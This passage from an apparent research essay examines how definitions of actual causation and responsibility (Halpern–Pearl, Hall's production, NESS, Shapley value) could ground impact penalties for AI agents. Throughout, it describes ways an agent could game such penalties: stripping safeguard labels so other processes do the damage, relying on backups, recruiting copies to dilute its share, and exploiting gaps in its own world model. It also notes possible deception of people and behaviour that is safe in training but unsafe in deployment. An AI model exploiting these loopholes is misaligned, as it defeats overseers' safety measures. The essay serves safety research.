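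They treat production as necessary but not sufficient for causation, and also require that the opposite of the candidate cause would not have caused the same effect. This gives the usual verdict that flipping the railway switch did not cause the train to arrive, since leaving the switch alone would also have caused it to arrive. Unfortunately, the requirement also rules out the first agent's action as a cause in the backup case. If the first agent had stayed idle, its idleness would have caused the backup to act, and so caused the outcome.

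Beckers and Vennekens accept that the two cases have the same structure, and attribute people's different reactions to how reliable the alternative is. Railway tracks hardly ever fail, but a boy waiting to throw a rock may well miss. Once the model allows for a miss, the first thrower is a cause. This plausibly explains people's reactions, but it would be a bad basis for a penalty, because an agent could do anything without being a cause as long as its backup never failed.

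Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition compares the paths by which an effect comes about, where a path is the list of variables between the candidate cause and the effect. $C = c$ causes $E = e$ if $C = c$ is a NESS cause of $E = e$ along some path $p$ and, for some alternative value $c'$, $C = c'$ would not have been a NESS cause of $E = e$ along $p$ or any part of it.

In the backup case, the first agent's action leads directly to the outcome. If that agent had done nothing, the outcome would have come about through the backup instead. The two paths differ, so the action is a cause. In the boulder case, the boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking let the hiker keep walking. Without the boulder, the hiker would have kept walking with no intermediate step. That path is empty, and an empty path counts as part of every path, so the boulder is not a cause, which is the right result.

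The definition still wrongly counts the railway switch as a cause, because each position of the switch sends the effect along its own route, as Lee and Bareinboim (2026) point out in *Productive Actual Causation*. They find the same fault in Beckers's 2025 definition for nondeterministic models. Their own definition requires every intermediate event to be a cause of the effect too. To test a candidate cause, they imagine it absent and may also change other variables, but only those that its absence would not have affected. This definition rejects the switch as a cause and accepts Suzy's throw.

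However, the definition also rules out the first agent as a cause in the simple model of the backup case, because the backup's behaviour changes when the first agent is idle. Lee and Bareinboim argue that any definition that rules out the switch must also rule out the first agent, unless the model contains a further fact that distinguishes the two cases.

### Two penalties compared

An impact penalty can use either relation. Let $D$ be the dependence penalty from the but-for comparison, which adds up the weights $w_i$ of all the events that depend on whether the agent follows its policy or does nothing. The production penalty $P$ needs no comparison:

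$$P = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

Here $p_i = 1$ if event $i$ happened and the agent helped to produce it in Hall's sense, and $p_i = 0$ otherwise. Now take five cases, each with one harm of weight 100:

- Backup agent: an agent deletes a customer's folder, which a backup would otherwise have deleted.
- Two agents together: two agents delete the folder at the same moment, and either command would have been enough.
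- Disabled safety device: an agent disconnects a boiler's emergency cut-off. The next day the thermostat sticks and the boiler explodes.
- Failure to prevent: the cut-off works, but an agent watching the boiler doesn't use it.
- Harmless switch: an agent flips a railway switch. The train takes the other track and hits a car parked beyond the point where the tracks rejoin.

The last column shows the penalty if $p_i$ uses the counterfactual NESS definition instead of Hall's.

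| Case | Dependence | Production | Counterfactual NESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup agent | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Two agents together | 0 each | 100 each | 100 each |
| Disabled safety device | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Failure to prevent | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Harmless switch | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Dependence gives the wrong answer in the two folder cases, and production gives the wrong answer in the disabled cut-off case, where the agent only removed something that would have stopped the explosion. Production also attributes the crash in the switch case to the agent, because the agent helped put the train on that track, the train's presence there helped produce the crash, and production is transitive.

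In the failure-to-prevent case, the dependence penalty is 0 only because the baseline is doing nothing, which is what the agent actually did. If the baseline were an agent that did its job, the penalty would be 100. Under counterfactual NESS, the agent is penalized because it could have used the cut-off, but so would be every other agent that could have used it. Hall similarly notes that if omissions counted as causes whenever an effect depended on them, the President's failure to walk in and interrupt would be among the causes of Hall's typing. A designer has to specify which agent had the job of watching the boiler, because neither dependence nor production determines that.

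### How an agent could exploit each one

An agent can lower a dependence penalty by making sure that something else would do the damage if it didn't. A production penalty instead gives it a reason to remove safeguards and let other processes do the damage. Suppose a server purges all folders every night except those with a "keep" label. An agent that wants a folder gone can delete it and incur a penalty of 100 units, or it can remove the label and be penalized only for that, because the purge then produces the deletion.

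Hall's definition excludes more effects, because on modest assumptions about the laws of nature, nothing can produce an omission. An agent that blocks a delivery of medicine doesn't produce the patient's lack of medicine. Likewise, an agent that locks a company's staff out of their accounts produces a changed password, but not the staff's failure to work that day.

Production can also depend on details hidden from a system's users. Hall describes a neuron that fires only if two others do. Both seem to produce the firing, but one just stops something inside the neuron from blocking it. Software has many such arrangements. A "delete" button may erase a file, or it may lift a block on a process that erases everything unprotected. Hall answers that whether something is a producer depends on how detailed the description is. That may be acceptable in conversation, but an agent in training could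 learn to prefer buttons that lift blocks. Beckers and Vennekens avoid the problem by counting omissions as links, so pressing either kind of button produces the deletion.

A designer could set the penalty to the larger of $D$ and $P$. This gives 100 for both folder cases and for the disabled cut-off. It also penalizes the harmless switch and the late email, so it would discourage some innocent actions. That is better than leaving a loophole, but a penalty that covers every remote consequence might stop the agent from acting at all.

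But the combined penalty also has a loophole. Suppose the company has already installed a second agent that will remove the "keep" label if the first doesn't. The first agent removes the label, and the purge deletes the folder. The deletion doesn't depend on the first agent, and the first agent didn't produce it, so both penalties are 0, apart from any penalty for removing the label.

### One concept or two

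Hall describes a case like this, in which a second escort would have shot down Enemy if Billy hadn't. Many people would still give Billy some credit for the bombing, although he didn't produce it and it didn't depend on him. Hall leaves the case unresolved but suggests holding fixed the fact that the second escort didn't fire. This is the Halpern–Pearl method, and it also gives the right answer about the label. Counterfactual NESS does too, because the two agents would have removed the label by different routes.

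In *Unified and Dis-unified Analyses of Causation*, Taylor (2005) argues that combined cases of this sort are a serious problem for the view that there are two concepts of causation. Taylor prefers a single account, modified from Jonathan Schaffer's. Beckers and Vennekens report that Hall later gave up the two-concept view.

The definitions have also moved closer together. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) combines six definitions of sufficiency with two of necessity to get twelve definitions of actual cause. One of the twelve is equivalent to the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, which had seemed to belong wholly to the counterfactual tradition.

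Unified accounts don't refute Hall's argument, though. Counterfactual NESS keeps Dependence, so it has to give up the claims that conflict with Dependence. Its verdict on the boulder shows that Transitivity is one of them. Someone who finds Transitivity or Locality obvious still has a reason to want a second concept of causation.

Hall also denies that simplicity makes a single concept more likely to be correct. Someone who has lost their keys might search the tidy half of a room first because it is easier to search, not because the keys are more likely to be there. That is a fair reply to anyone who objects to having two concepts at all, but it doesn't help with the second escort case.

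Pluralists also disagree about where to draw the line. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* separates contributing to an event in any way from making the particular difference that interests us. When a firing squad of eight kills a prisoner with eight deadly shots, each member contributes to the death, but only the squad as a whole makes the difference between life and death. If a dog barks in the distance as Suzy and Billy throw their rocks at a window, the bark also contributes to the window's breaking, because it makes the glass vibrate very slightly. Contribution in this sense is much too broad a basis for a penalty, and the difference that interests us depends on who is asking.

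Having two concepts causes an investigator little trouble, because an incident report can record both what an agent produced and what depended on it. A penalty has to be a single number, and no formula using only $D$ and $P$ can set it properly, as the case of the agent that removed the label shows. For the deleted folder, $D$ and $P$ are both 0, just as they are for an agent that never touched the server, so any such formula would give the two agents the same penalty for it.

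## How the verdict depends on the variables in the model

The verdicts so far depend on the chosen models, and a different model of the same events can give a different verdict. In the Suzy and Billy example, the Halpern–Pearl definition singled out Suzy's throw as a cause when the model had variables for whether each rock hits. If the model instead has variables only for the two throws and the bottle, the equation for the bottle is $BS = \max(ST, BT)$. This equation is symmetric in the two throws, so the definition can't single out Suzy's.

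*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2010) describes another model, in which a single variable is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle and 0 if Billy's does. A rock hits at either value, so the bottle shatters whatever we change, and Suzy's throw isn't a cause in this model.

They conclude that one can argue that one event preempted another only with a variable whose value depends on which event was the actual cause. In a murder trial, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered the body. For the two cleanup agents whose commands arrived a moment apart, it could be a server log showing which command removed the folder.

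### Adding variables to a forest fire

Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn it down. With $L = 1$ for the lightning, $MD = 1$ for the dropped match and $FF = 1$ for the fire, $FF = \max(L, MD)$. Halpern considers adding variables for how the fire came about:

$$A = L \times (1 - MD), \qquad B = (1 - L) \times MD, \qquad C = L \times MD$$

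$A$ stands for a fire from lightning alone, $B$ for one from the match alone, and $C$ for one from both. The modified version then gives these verdicts:

| Added variables | Equation for the fire | Lightning | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $FF = \max(L, MD)$ | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| $A$, $B$ and $C$ | $FF = \max(A, B, C)$ | Cause | Cause |
| $B$ only | $FF = \max(L, B)$ | Cause | Not part of a cause |
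| $A$ only | $FF = \max(MD, A)$ | Not part of a cause | Cause |

In the second row, we can hold $A$ and $B$ at their actual value of 0. If we then set $L$ to 0, $C$ becomes 0 and there is no fire, so the lightning is a cause. The same goes for the match. In the third row, holding $B$ at 0 and setting $L$ to 0 again prevents the fire, but setting $MD$ to 0 does not, because the equation for the fire contains $L$ itself. In the last row, which Halpern doesn't discuss, the lightning and the match swap the roles they have in the third.

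Halpern considers these results desirable. Someone who adds only $B$ cares only whether lightning was responsible for the fire, and the match made no difference to that. This is reasonable if the question is settled in advance, but otherwise an arsonist's lawyer would choose the third row and a prosecutor the fourth. The third row also has the same equations as a case of a preempted backup, in which the match landed after lightning had already burned the forest.

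An AI agent could benefit in the same way. Suppose both cleanup agents list a folder for deletion at midnight. If the second agent's model has a variable for "deleted on my listing alone" but no matching variable for the first agent, the second agent's listing doesn't count as even part of a cause of the deletion.

The modified version does ignore such choices in fault trees, a large class of models. *Actual causality in fault trees* shows that its verdicts there depend only on which combinations of basic failures bring the system down, not on the intermediate steps in the diagram. Under the original and updated versions, two trees that fail in the same circumstances can have different causes. Fault trees combine failures with "and" and "or" but never with "not", so removing one failure can't cause another, and there is never a backup to hold fixed. The result therefore doesn't cover backup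 agents, which act only if the first agent does *not*.

### What makes a model a good one

Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the choice of variables in a causal model is partly subjective, but that the equations are objective, because once someone has picked the variables, the world determines what would follow from changing each of them. When asked why a car crashed, a traffic engineer may point to the design of the road, a sociologist to the pub beside it, and a psychologist to the driver's recent break-up, and there is a reasonable model for each answer. But some models are worse than others because they are misleading about what an intervention would do.

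A model can fail because one of its variables has too few values. Suppose a homeowner's front door is stuck and opens only with a solid push. A variable with two values, solid push or not, is enough to model whether the door opens. But if any push would also set off the burglar alarm, the variable needs a third value for a gentle push, or the model can't represent what triggers the alarm.

A variable can also combine events that the model should keep separate. For example, a careless camper will go camping in June unless the forest burns in May, and will start a fire if he goes. If the model has one variable $F$ for "there is a fire" and sets $C = 1$ if he goes, the equations are $C = 1 - F$ and $F = C$, which have no solution. Using separate variables for a fire in May and a fire in June removes the contradiction.

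Different variables shouldn't stand for logically related events, either. If one variable is whether Martha says hello and another is whether she says it loudly, the model allows a meaningless intervention in which she says it loudly without saying it. Halpern and Hitchcock raise the same objection to a model of the railway switch that Halpern and Pearl considered. It has one variable for whether the train takes the left track and another for whether it takes the right, although it can't take both. Halpern and Hitchcock prefer the model with variables for whether each track is blocked, in which the modified version doesn't count the switch as a cause.

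This rule is an improvement because it separates the switch from the backup agent without ranking what is normal. Two agents can both act or both stay idle, so the backup model doesn't break it. But the rule doesn't help with the assassin who uses poison only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote. Poison and antidote are independent substances, so the model of that case is as acceptable as the backup model.

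### Whether verdicts settle down

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that a model has enough variables if adding more no longer changes the verdict. They left open when that happens. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, gave a partial answer for the updated version of the definition, considering only *conservative* additions, which leave every relation among the old variables as it was. Even then, the verdict can alternate forever. The bodyguard who puts an antidote in unpoisoned coffee shows how:

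1. The model contains only the antidote and the victim's survival. The victim survives with or without the antidote, so it isn't a cause.
2. Add an assassin who could have used poison but didn't. This is the bogus prevention case, in which the updated version counts the antidote as a cause.
3. Add a variable for whether the antidote neutralised this assassin's poison. It actually neutralised nothing. If we imagine the poison but return this variable to its actual value, the victim dies despite the antidote, so the antidote fails the second part of AC2 and is no longer a cause.
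4. Add a second assassin who didn't use poison either, and the antidote is a cause again.

Under the modified version, the antidote alternates in the same way between being part of a cause and not.

Halpern finds this disconcerting but not a problem in practice, because most variables that we haven't noticed matter only in very abnormal circumstances. Suppose we rank situations by normality, and it is always abnormal for a new variable to differ from the value its equation gives. Halpern proves that adding variables conservatively then can't turn a single event from a non-cause into a cause, so an event that stops being a cause can't become one again. A *combination* of events can still go from non-cause to cause and back.

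Halpern admits that the assumption is strong. Suzy's throw counts as a cause partly because we can consider a situation in which neither child throws, and that situation also departs from what the equations give. The result is also awkward for an impact penalty, because if new variables can stop a single action from being a cause of a harm but can't make it one, an agent that computes its own penalty has a reason to keep adding variables.

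The plain but-for test is stable without any such assumption. A conservative addition preserves what would happen to the old variables if we changed any of them, so it also preserves which of them depend on which. The Halpern–Pearl verdicts can change because the definition also lets us hold other variables fixed, including new ones, which is how it handles backups. A designer who replaces the but-for test with the Halpern–Pearl definition to handle backups must therefore also defend a choice of variables.

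### Definitions that survive pruning

Gallow (2021), in *A model-invariant theory of causation*, asks which variables we can remove from a model without changing the verdict. An earlier draft, *Causation, Production, and Dependence* (Gallow, 2018), sets out the rules. We can drop an exogenous variable, such as the presence of oxygen in a model of a match, and put its actual value into the equations, as long as each remaining equation can still give every value of its variable. Under the same condition, we can drop an intermediate variable if it has one direct cause and at most one direct effect, and no arrow runs directly from that cause to that effect.

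The Halpern–Pearl definition fails this test in the early cleanup case, where agent A marks the folder and agent B sees the mark and holds off. The equations were

$$C_A = A, \qquad C_B = B \times (1 - A), \qquad F = \max(C_A, C_B)$$

Agent B was on duty, so we can replace $B$ with 1. Then $C_B = 1 - A$ is a mere link between $A$ and $F$, and we can drop it too:

$$C_A = A, \qquad F = \max(C_A,\, 1 - A)$$

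In the first model, A's mark is a cause of the deletion because we can hold B's command at its actual value of 0. The second model contains nothing false, but it has no variable for B's command. If we set $A$ to 0 in that model, the equation gives $F = 1$ whether or not we hold $C_A$ fixed, so the mark is not a cause.

Gallow's own definition depends on which states count as defaults, such as a neuron's not firing or, presumably, an agent's doing nothing. If the cause and the effect both depart from their defaults, a suitable chain between them is enough for causation. Both models contain such a chain, from A's mark through A's command to the deletion, so the mark is a cause in both.

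This has a drawback, which Gallow acknowledges in the talk *Causation as Production and Dependence* (2018). When the cause or effect is a default state, causation requires dependence. So if one agent blocks a delivery of medicine that a second agent would otherwise have blocked, the first doesn't cause the medicine's absence. A penalty based on this definition would therefore reopen the backup loophole for harms that consist of something not happening.

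People using the theory still have to choose a model. The theory guarantees the same verdict in all *correct* models that differ only in inessential variables, and Gallow counts a model as incorrect if it treats a cause and its preempted backup alike. In *Apt Causal Models and The Relativity of Actual Causation*, McDonald (2022) argues that even a model's accuracy depends on which possibilities we consider. For instance, "the vase breaks if the robot moves it" is accurate as long as we consider only possibilities in which the door slams. In *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, McDonald concludes that anyone who analyses causation with causal models has to treat it as a relation between a cause, an effect and some third thing.

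### An agent that uses its own model

An AI agent that computes an impact penalty while acting has only its current model of the world, which it may have learned itself, whereas an investigator can revise a poor model after criticism. The simplest consequence is that the penalty excludes effects on anything missing from the agent's model. If an office agent's model covers emails and calendars but not flights, the agent incurs no penalty for making a partner miss a flight.

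A more detailed model can be just as dangerous. Suppose the penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of variables that an action affects, and the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$R(a) - \lambda\, n(a)$$

In training, the robot's model has twenty variables. Walking around the vase affects two of them and walking through it affects five, so the penalty for the detour is $3\lambda$ smaller. Later the robot learns physics, and its model then has variables for $N$ particles. As Arbital points out, every act has some effect on every particle it can ever influence, since even a twitch of the thumb sends out faint gravitational ripples. Both routes now incur the same penalty, $\lambda N$, so the robot takes whichever route earns more reward.

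The robot would then be safe in training and unsafe in use, although nobody had changed the penalty. Arbital adds that this might not happen until the AI was too intelligent for anyone to shut down. The Halpern–Pearl definition does not prevent this, because each of these tiny effects passes the but-for test.

A penalty can instead measure how much things change, for example by adding up how far each atom moves compared with a world in which the AI does nothing. This could fail in the opposite direction, because the sum may be zero for every action if the AI comes to model the world in terms of quarks and no longer has variables for atoms. Arbital therefore considers a distance that applies within any model the AI might adopt, whether of quarks, atoms or chess moves, but notes that this already sounds far from trivial to define.

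### Impact under any description

Alex Turner, who helped develop attainable utility preservation, once said that an agent's measured impact should stay roughly the same if the agent represents the world differently but does the same things with the same effects.

No measure based on an agent's model can satisfy the demand if it is taken literally, because a model without the vase gives no information about the vase. A weaker version would require the same impact in any two models that contain everything relevant and agree about what each action would lead to. The Halpern–Pearl definition doesn't meet even that, as the example of the endless assassins shows. The but-for test meets it for each fact, but the total penalty still depends on how the designer counts the facts. A robot that breaks a vase changes one variable in a model of objects and fifty in a model with a variable for each of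 fifty shards. To keep the total the same, the designer has to give each shard a fiftieth of the vase's weight, which means deciding what a vase is worth in terms of its parts.

Turner later moved away from lists of effects. Writing as TurnTrout (2019), in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he argued that talk of side effects assumes a way of dividing the world into discrete effects, and that an event matters when it changes someone's ability to get what they want. A division of the world is then good enough if it can represent what that person cares about. This standard is much easier to meet, and it handles the case of the shards, since the owner wants a vase however many variables describe it. But the agent's model must then include what people care about, which designers had hoped not to specify.

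John Wentworth raised a further difficulty in a comment on the post. What people want is a function of variables in their own models of the world, and those variables may not correspond to anything real. For example, some people want ghosts to be happy. An agent that preserves their ability to believe the ghosts are happy has a reason to deceive them. It is unclear what the agent should do if it tries to preserve the ghosts' actual happiness instead.

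### What learned world models contain

How bad these problems are in practice depends on what agents learn, and there is some theoretical reason for optimism. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reports a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The paper also gives an algorithm for recovering a world model from an agent's behaviour, which developers might use to debug the agent.

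Experiments on current systems are less encouraging. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, three systems that learn a compressed internal model of their environment, on deliberately simple tasks such as swinging up a pendulum or balancing a pole on a cart. They gave each model a sequence of actions and compared the internal states it predicted with the states it inferred from what actually happened. No system solved its task by faithfully modelling the environment, and those that learned from camera images often estimated velocity poorly.

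This didn't show up in the reward the agents earned. Across 30 tasks, a version of TD-MPC2 showed no correlation between reward and the accuracy of its predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate reward and choose actions, and planned with its internal model alone. When the model had learned from images, performance on the pendulum and the cart dropped sharply, so the other parts had been making up for a poor model. They can't do that for a penalty, which compares what would follow from acting with what would follow from doing nothing. An agent can be good at its task while predicting both badly.

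These systems are small, and the result doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns agents that can adapt to many changes. But it means developers can't infer from an agent's good performance that its model is fit for measuring impact.

Other researchers ask when a system can recover the true causal variables. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, formally define causal world models and relate them to results on which parts can be recovered from data. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) studies models that learn by predicting their own encoding of the next observation, given the agent's action. It proves that, under certain assumptions, these models recover the true causal variables, though possibly in a different order and each on a different scale.

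That exception matters for a penalty. If a model stores the cube of a temperature instead of the temperature, a rise from 1 to 2 degrees becomes a rise from 1 to 8. Whether the agent changed the temperature is the same on both scales, but the size of the change is different. So even a perfect result of this kind would support yes-or-no verdicts about dependence but would not determine the size of the penalty.

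### Using more than one model

A designer could instead compute the penalty with a separate model that stays fixed whatever the agent learns about particles. This prevents the change between training and use, but the agent may learn about variables that the fixed model leaves out, and training would then favour plans whose harm falls on those variables. The designer would have to keep updating the model and check each time that the penalty still distinguished harmful actions from harmless ones.

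We can use causal abstraction for part of that check. A coarse model is a sound abstraction of a detailed one if working out an action's result in detail and then simplifying it gives the same answer as simplifying first and then predicting the result. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use a closely related condition, but also require that the simplified model lose no information about the environment's state. An ordinary abstraction may lose information, so passing the check doesn't show that the coarse model includes everything that matters. It also doesn't settle Halpern–Pearl verdicts, since the models with and without the extra assassins match on every variable they share.

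Gallow notes that one could also compare verdicts across models, counting an event as a cause either if it is one in *some* correct model or only if it is one in *all* of them. Under the first rule, it is hard to show that anything is *not* a cause, and Halpern's construction makes this harder still, because adding one far-fetched variable can turn almost any unrelated event into a cause. Under the second rule, hardly anything is a cause. In the forest fire example, the arsonist is not a cause in one model and the lightning is not a cause in another, so neither would count as a cause of the fire.

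Either rule therefore needs a restricted set of models. Beckers uses the first rule but allows only simplifications of the true model, and an agent in an office doesn't have the true model. An investigator could use Halpern and Hitchcock's criteria to narrow the set, and can also hear objections from someone with a rival model. In training, only the agent has a reason to contest the penalty's model, and it does so by finding actions the model fails to count.

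## Dividing an effect among several causes

Even with a good model, the Halpern–Pearl definition only sorts events into causes and non-causes. Suppose again that two cleanup agents list the same folder for deletion at midnight, that either listing is enough to delete it, and that losing the folder is a harm of 100 units. Each listing is part of a cause. If the designer penalises each agent for the whole harm, the penalties add up to 200 units. A designer who wants the total to match the harm has to divide the 100 units between the agents.

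### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an event came to being decisive. An event that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. For a cause, the degree is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the effect depend on it. An event that passes the but-for test needs no other changes, so its degree is 1. Each cleanup agent's listing would become decisive if the other agent didn't list the folder, so its degree is 1/2.

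Their main example is an election that a candidate wins 11–0. If one voter had switched, the candidate would still have won. But if five others had switched, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote for the candidate would have been decisive. So $k = 5$, and each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate actually wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1. In a 1001–0 win, each has a degree of 1/501.

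These degrees needn't add up to 1. They add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and to 6 in the 6–5 election, where each of the six majority voters is decisive. If a designer multiplied each degree by the size of the harm, six agents whose actions were all necessary for a 100-unit harm would be assigned 600 units in total.

Degrees of responsibility also differ between versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition. In Livengood's election, the winner gets 17 votes, the runner-up 2 and a third candidate none. Each of the winner's supporters has a degree of 1/8, because seven others would have to switch to the runner-up before that supporter's vote could decide the outcome. Under the updated version, each of the runner-up's supporters has a degree of 1/9, because if eight of the winner's supporters switched to the third candidate, a runner-up's supporter could create a tie by switching too. This makes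 someone who voted against the winner almost as responsible for the victory as someone who voted for the winner. The modified version sensibly gives the runner-up's supporters a degree of 0.

The degree also depends on how we count changes. Suzy's throw becomes decisive if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. That changes nothing about what happened, so Chockler and Halpern give her a degree of 1. But it means imagining that Billy's accurate throw misses even when Suzy doesn't throw. If we exclude that as unreasonable, we have to suppose instead that Billy didn't throw, and her degree drops to 1/2. Chockler's later definition, in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), counts every variable we set, even if its value stays the same, which also gives 1/2. For a penalty, 1 is the better answer, because otherwise an agent could halve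 its penalty by keeping a backup that never does anything.

The degrees so far assume that we know all the facts. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of *blame*, which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10 if they think all ten are equally likely to have it. This definition could reward an agent for staying ignorant. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may instead use what the person should have known, as with a doctor who never checked a drug's side effects.

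### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, which studies how to divide a group's gains or costs among its members. Imagine that the agents join in one at a time, in a random order, and that each is charged for the difference it makes on joining. An agent's share is its average charge over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

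Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ agents, and $v(S)$ is the size of the effect if only the agents in $S$ act. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before agent $i$.

For the two cleanup agents, $v$ is 0 if neither acts and 100 if either or both do. If agent A joins before agent B, A adds 100 units and B adds nothing. In the other order, B adds 100 and A adds nothing. So

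$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 100) = 50$$

and B's share is also 50. Shapley shares always add up to the whole effect. The table compares the rules, multiplying the degree of responsibility by 100, and adds a case in which the server deletes the folder only if both agents list it.

| | Either listing is enough | Both listings are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 0 each | 100 each |
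| Degree of responsibility | 50 each | 100 each |
| Shapley value | 50 each | 50 each |

The Shapley value works well when either listing is enough, but it gives agents a bad incentive when both are necessary. Suppose each agent earns 60 units for listing the folder. With a penalty of 50 each, both list it, and the net result is 120 − 100 = 20 units. If only one had listed it, the folder would have survived and that agent would still have earned 60. With a penalty of 100 each, neither agent gains by listing the folder when the other does.

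The Shapley value also does not depend on which cause actually produced the effect. If both agents send delete commands and A's arrives first, $v$ is the same as before, so B's share is 50 units even though its command deleted nothing. A designer can avoid this by first using a definition of actual cause to decide which agents get a share.

### Many copies of one system

Suppose a thousand copies of one AI system each send a request to a server, and 600 requests are enough to crash it. Under the but-for test, no copy caused the crash. If 400 copies had held back, each of the others would have been decisive, so each copy's degree of responsibility is 1/401. Its Shapley share is 1/1000. For a 100-unit harm, each copy's share is about 0.25 units by degree of responsibility and 0.1 by Shapley value, so a copy that gains half a unit from its request has no reason to hold back under either measure.

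An agent can also reduce its share by adding contributors. If a harm requires 600 requests and exactly 600 copies send one, each copy has a degree of responsibility of 1. If one more copy joins, each copy's degree drops to 1/2. The Shapley share barely changes, from 1/600 to 1/601, but it falls quickly with added contributors when any one agent would have been enough. Suppose a single copy could cause 100 units of harm and gain 30 units by doing so. It refuses to act alone because the harm outweighs the gain. If three more copies take part, each of the four has a 25-unit share of the harm under either rule, so each has a net gain of 5 units from acting.

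One remedy is to divide the reward as well. If the four copies split the 30 units, each gets 7.5, which is less than its penalty of 25. But this works only if one designer sets all the rewards, so it wouldn't help with copies that work for different companies.

Another remedy is to treat the copies as one agent. A model can include a variable for the system's policy, which determines what every copy does. If changing the policy would have stopped all the requests, the policy passes the but-for test and has a degree of responsibility of 1, however many copies there are. Because there is only one agent, its Shapley share is the full 100 units.

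This requires some reason to think the copies act as a unit. Halpern discusses a similar problem in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014). One voter controls eight votes and another controls three, and all eleven go to the winner. If neither can split their votes, the voter with eight has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the voter with three has 0. If they can split them, the degree for the voter with three rises to 1/2, because those three votes would be decisive if the other voter had split 4–4. It would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger had a thousand.

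Copies of a language model can act differently, since they receive different instructions and their outputs are partly random. For an impact penalty, it still makes sense to group copies whose behaviour comes from the same training run, because training changes them all together. The case for grouping them is weaker when assigning blame, since a copy that a user tricked into attacking a server differs from one that attacked it unprompted. It is also unclear how to count two companies' models that behave alike because they learned from similar data.

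### Teams of agents that act over time

In the cases above, each agent acts once. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that act repeatedly, each with only partial information. They start from a version of the degree of responsibility that belongs to agents rather than single actions:

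$$\frac{m}{k}$$

In this formula, $k$ is the number of actions in a cause plus the number we hold fixed to reveal it, and $m$ is the number of the agent's actions in the cause. The agent's degree is the largest value of this fraction over all the causes.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found that an agent can manipulate its degree of responsibility. Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's water at the first opportunity, and would have done so at the second if the water had still been clean. To make the death depend on the first poisoning, we have to hold fixed that the assassin didn't poison the water later. That gives $m = 1$ and $k = 2$, a degree of 1/2. An assassin with no plan for a second attempt would have a degree of 1, so planning one halves the assassin's responsibility. Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by leaving the agent's own fixed actions out of $k$, which gives a degree of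 1 in both cases.

Counting by agent also keeps an agent from lowering its degree by recruiting others. Suppose an agent sends enough traffic to crash a server and invites a second agent to do the same. The two agents' traffic forms a cause, in which the first agent's share is 1/2. But the first agent's traffic and its invitation also form a cause, since without them there would have been no traffic. Both actions are its own, so its degree is 2/2, or 1. This works only if the model has a variable for the invitation. An agent can still lower its degree by waiting until others are already attacking the server and then joining in.

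Triantafyllou and colleagues also object to some of what counts as a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine instead. If we hold the poisoned wine fixed, the victim would have lived had the antidote been in the wine, so the bodyguard's action counts as a cause of the death. But if the antidote had been in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. Under their own definition, the bodyguard's action is not a cause, because the cause and the actions held fixed must together include nothing unnecessary. The bodyguard's action is unnecessary because changing the assassin's choice alone would have saved the victim. Their definition also excludes an action from a cause if, in the imagined situation, the agent would have been acting on different information.

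To see how much these requirements matter, they simulated 50 card games between two teams of two at each of five game sizes and looked for the actions that had kept one team from winning. By their standard, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition misclassified at least two of that team's moves in half of the games where it made twelve. Correcting such errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on the rule for dividing responsibility. The method searches every alternative set of moves and assumes full knowledge of the agents' policies, so it would be hard to use on a team of language models.

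An earlier paper by the same researchers, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divides a team's average shortfall from its best possible performance, instead of a single outcome. Here $v(S)$ is how much the team would improve if the agents in $S$ changed their policies as well as they could and the rest carried on as before. One might want a rule with four properties:

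- The shares add up to the whole shortfall.
- Agents that contribute equally to it get equal shares.
- An agent that makes no difference to any group gets nothing.
- An agent never gets a larger share for adopting a policy that improves the team's performance.

They proved that no rule has all four properties. The Shapley value lacks the last one, which they showed with an example where two agents control one figure on a grid. One agent moves the figure. The other predicts those moves and can override them, but overriding carries a penalty. The second agent helps the team most when its prediction is correct, but its Shapley share is lowest when the prediction is wrong, so it would do its job worse if it minimised its share.

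They therefore propose *average participation*, which gives up the first property for a weaker form of the last. It splits each group's potential improvement equally among the members who make a difference to at least one group, then averages over all groups. They compared the rules on a task in which four agents all make the wrong choice, and some minimum number have to change before the team does better. Their formulas give these totals, as multiples of the shortfall:

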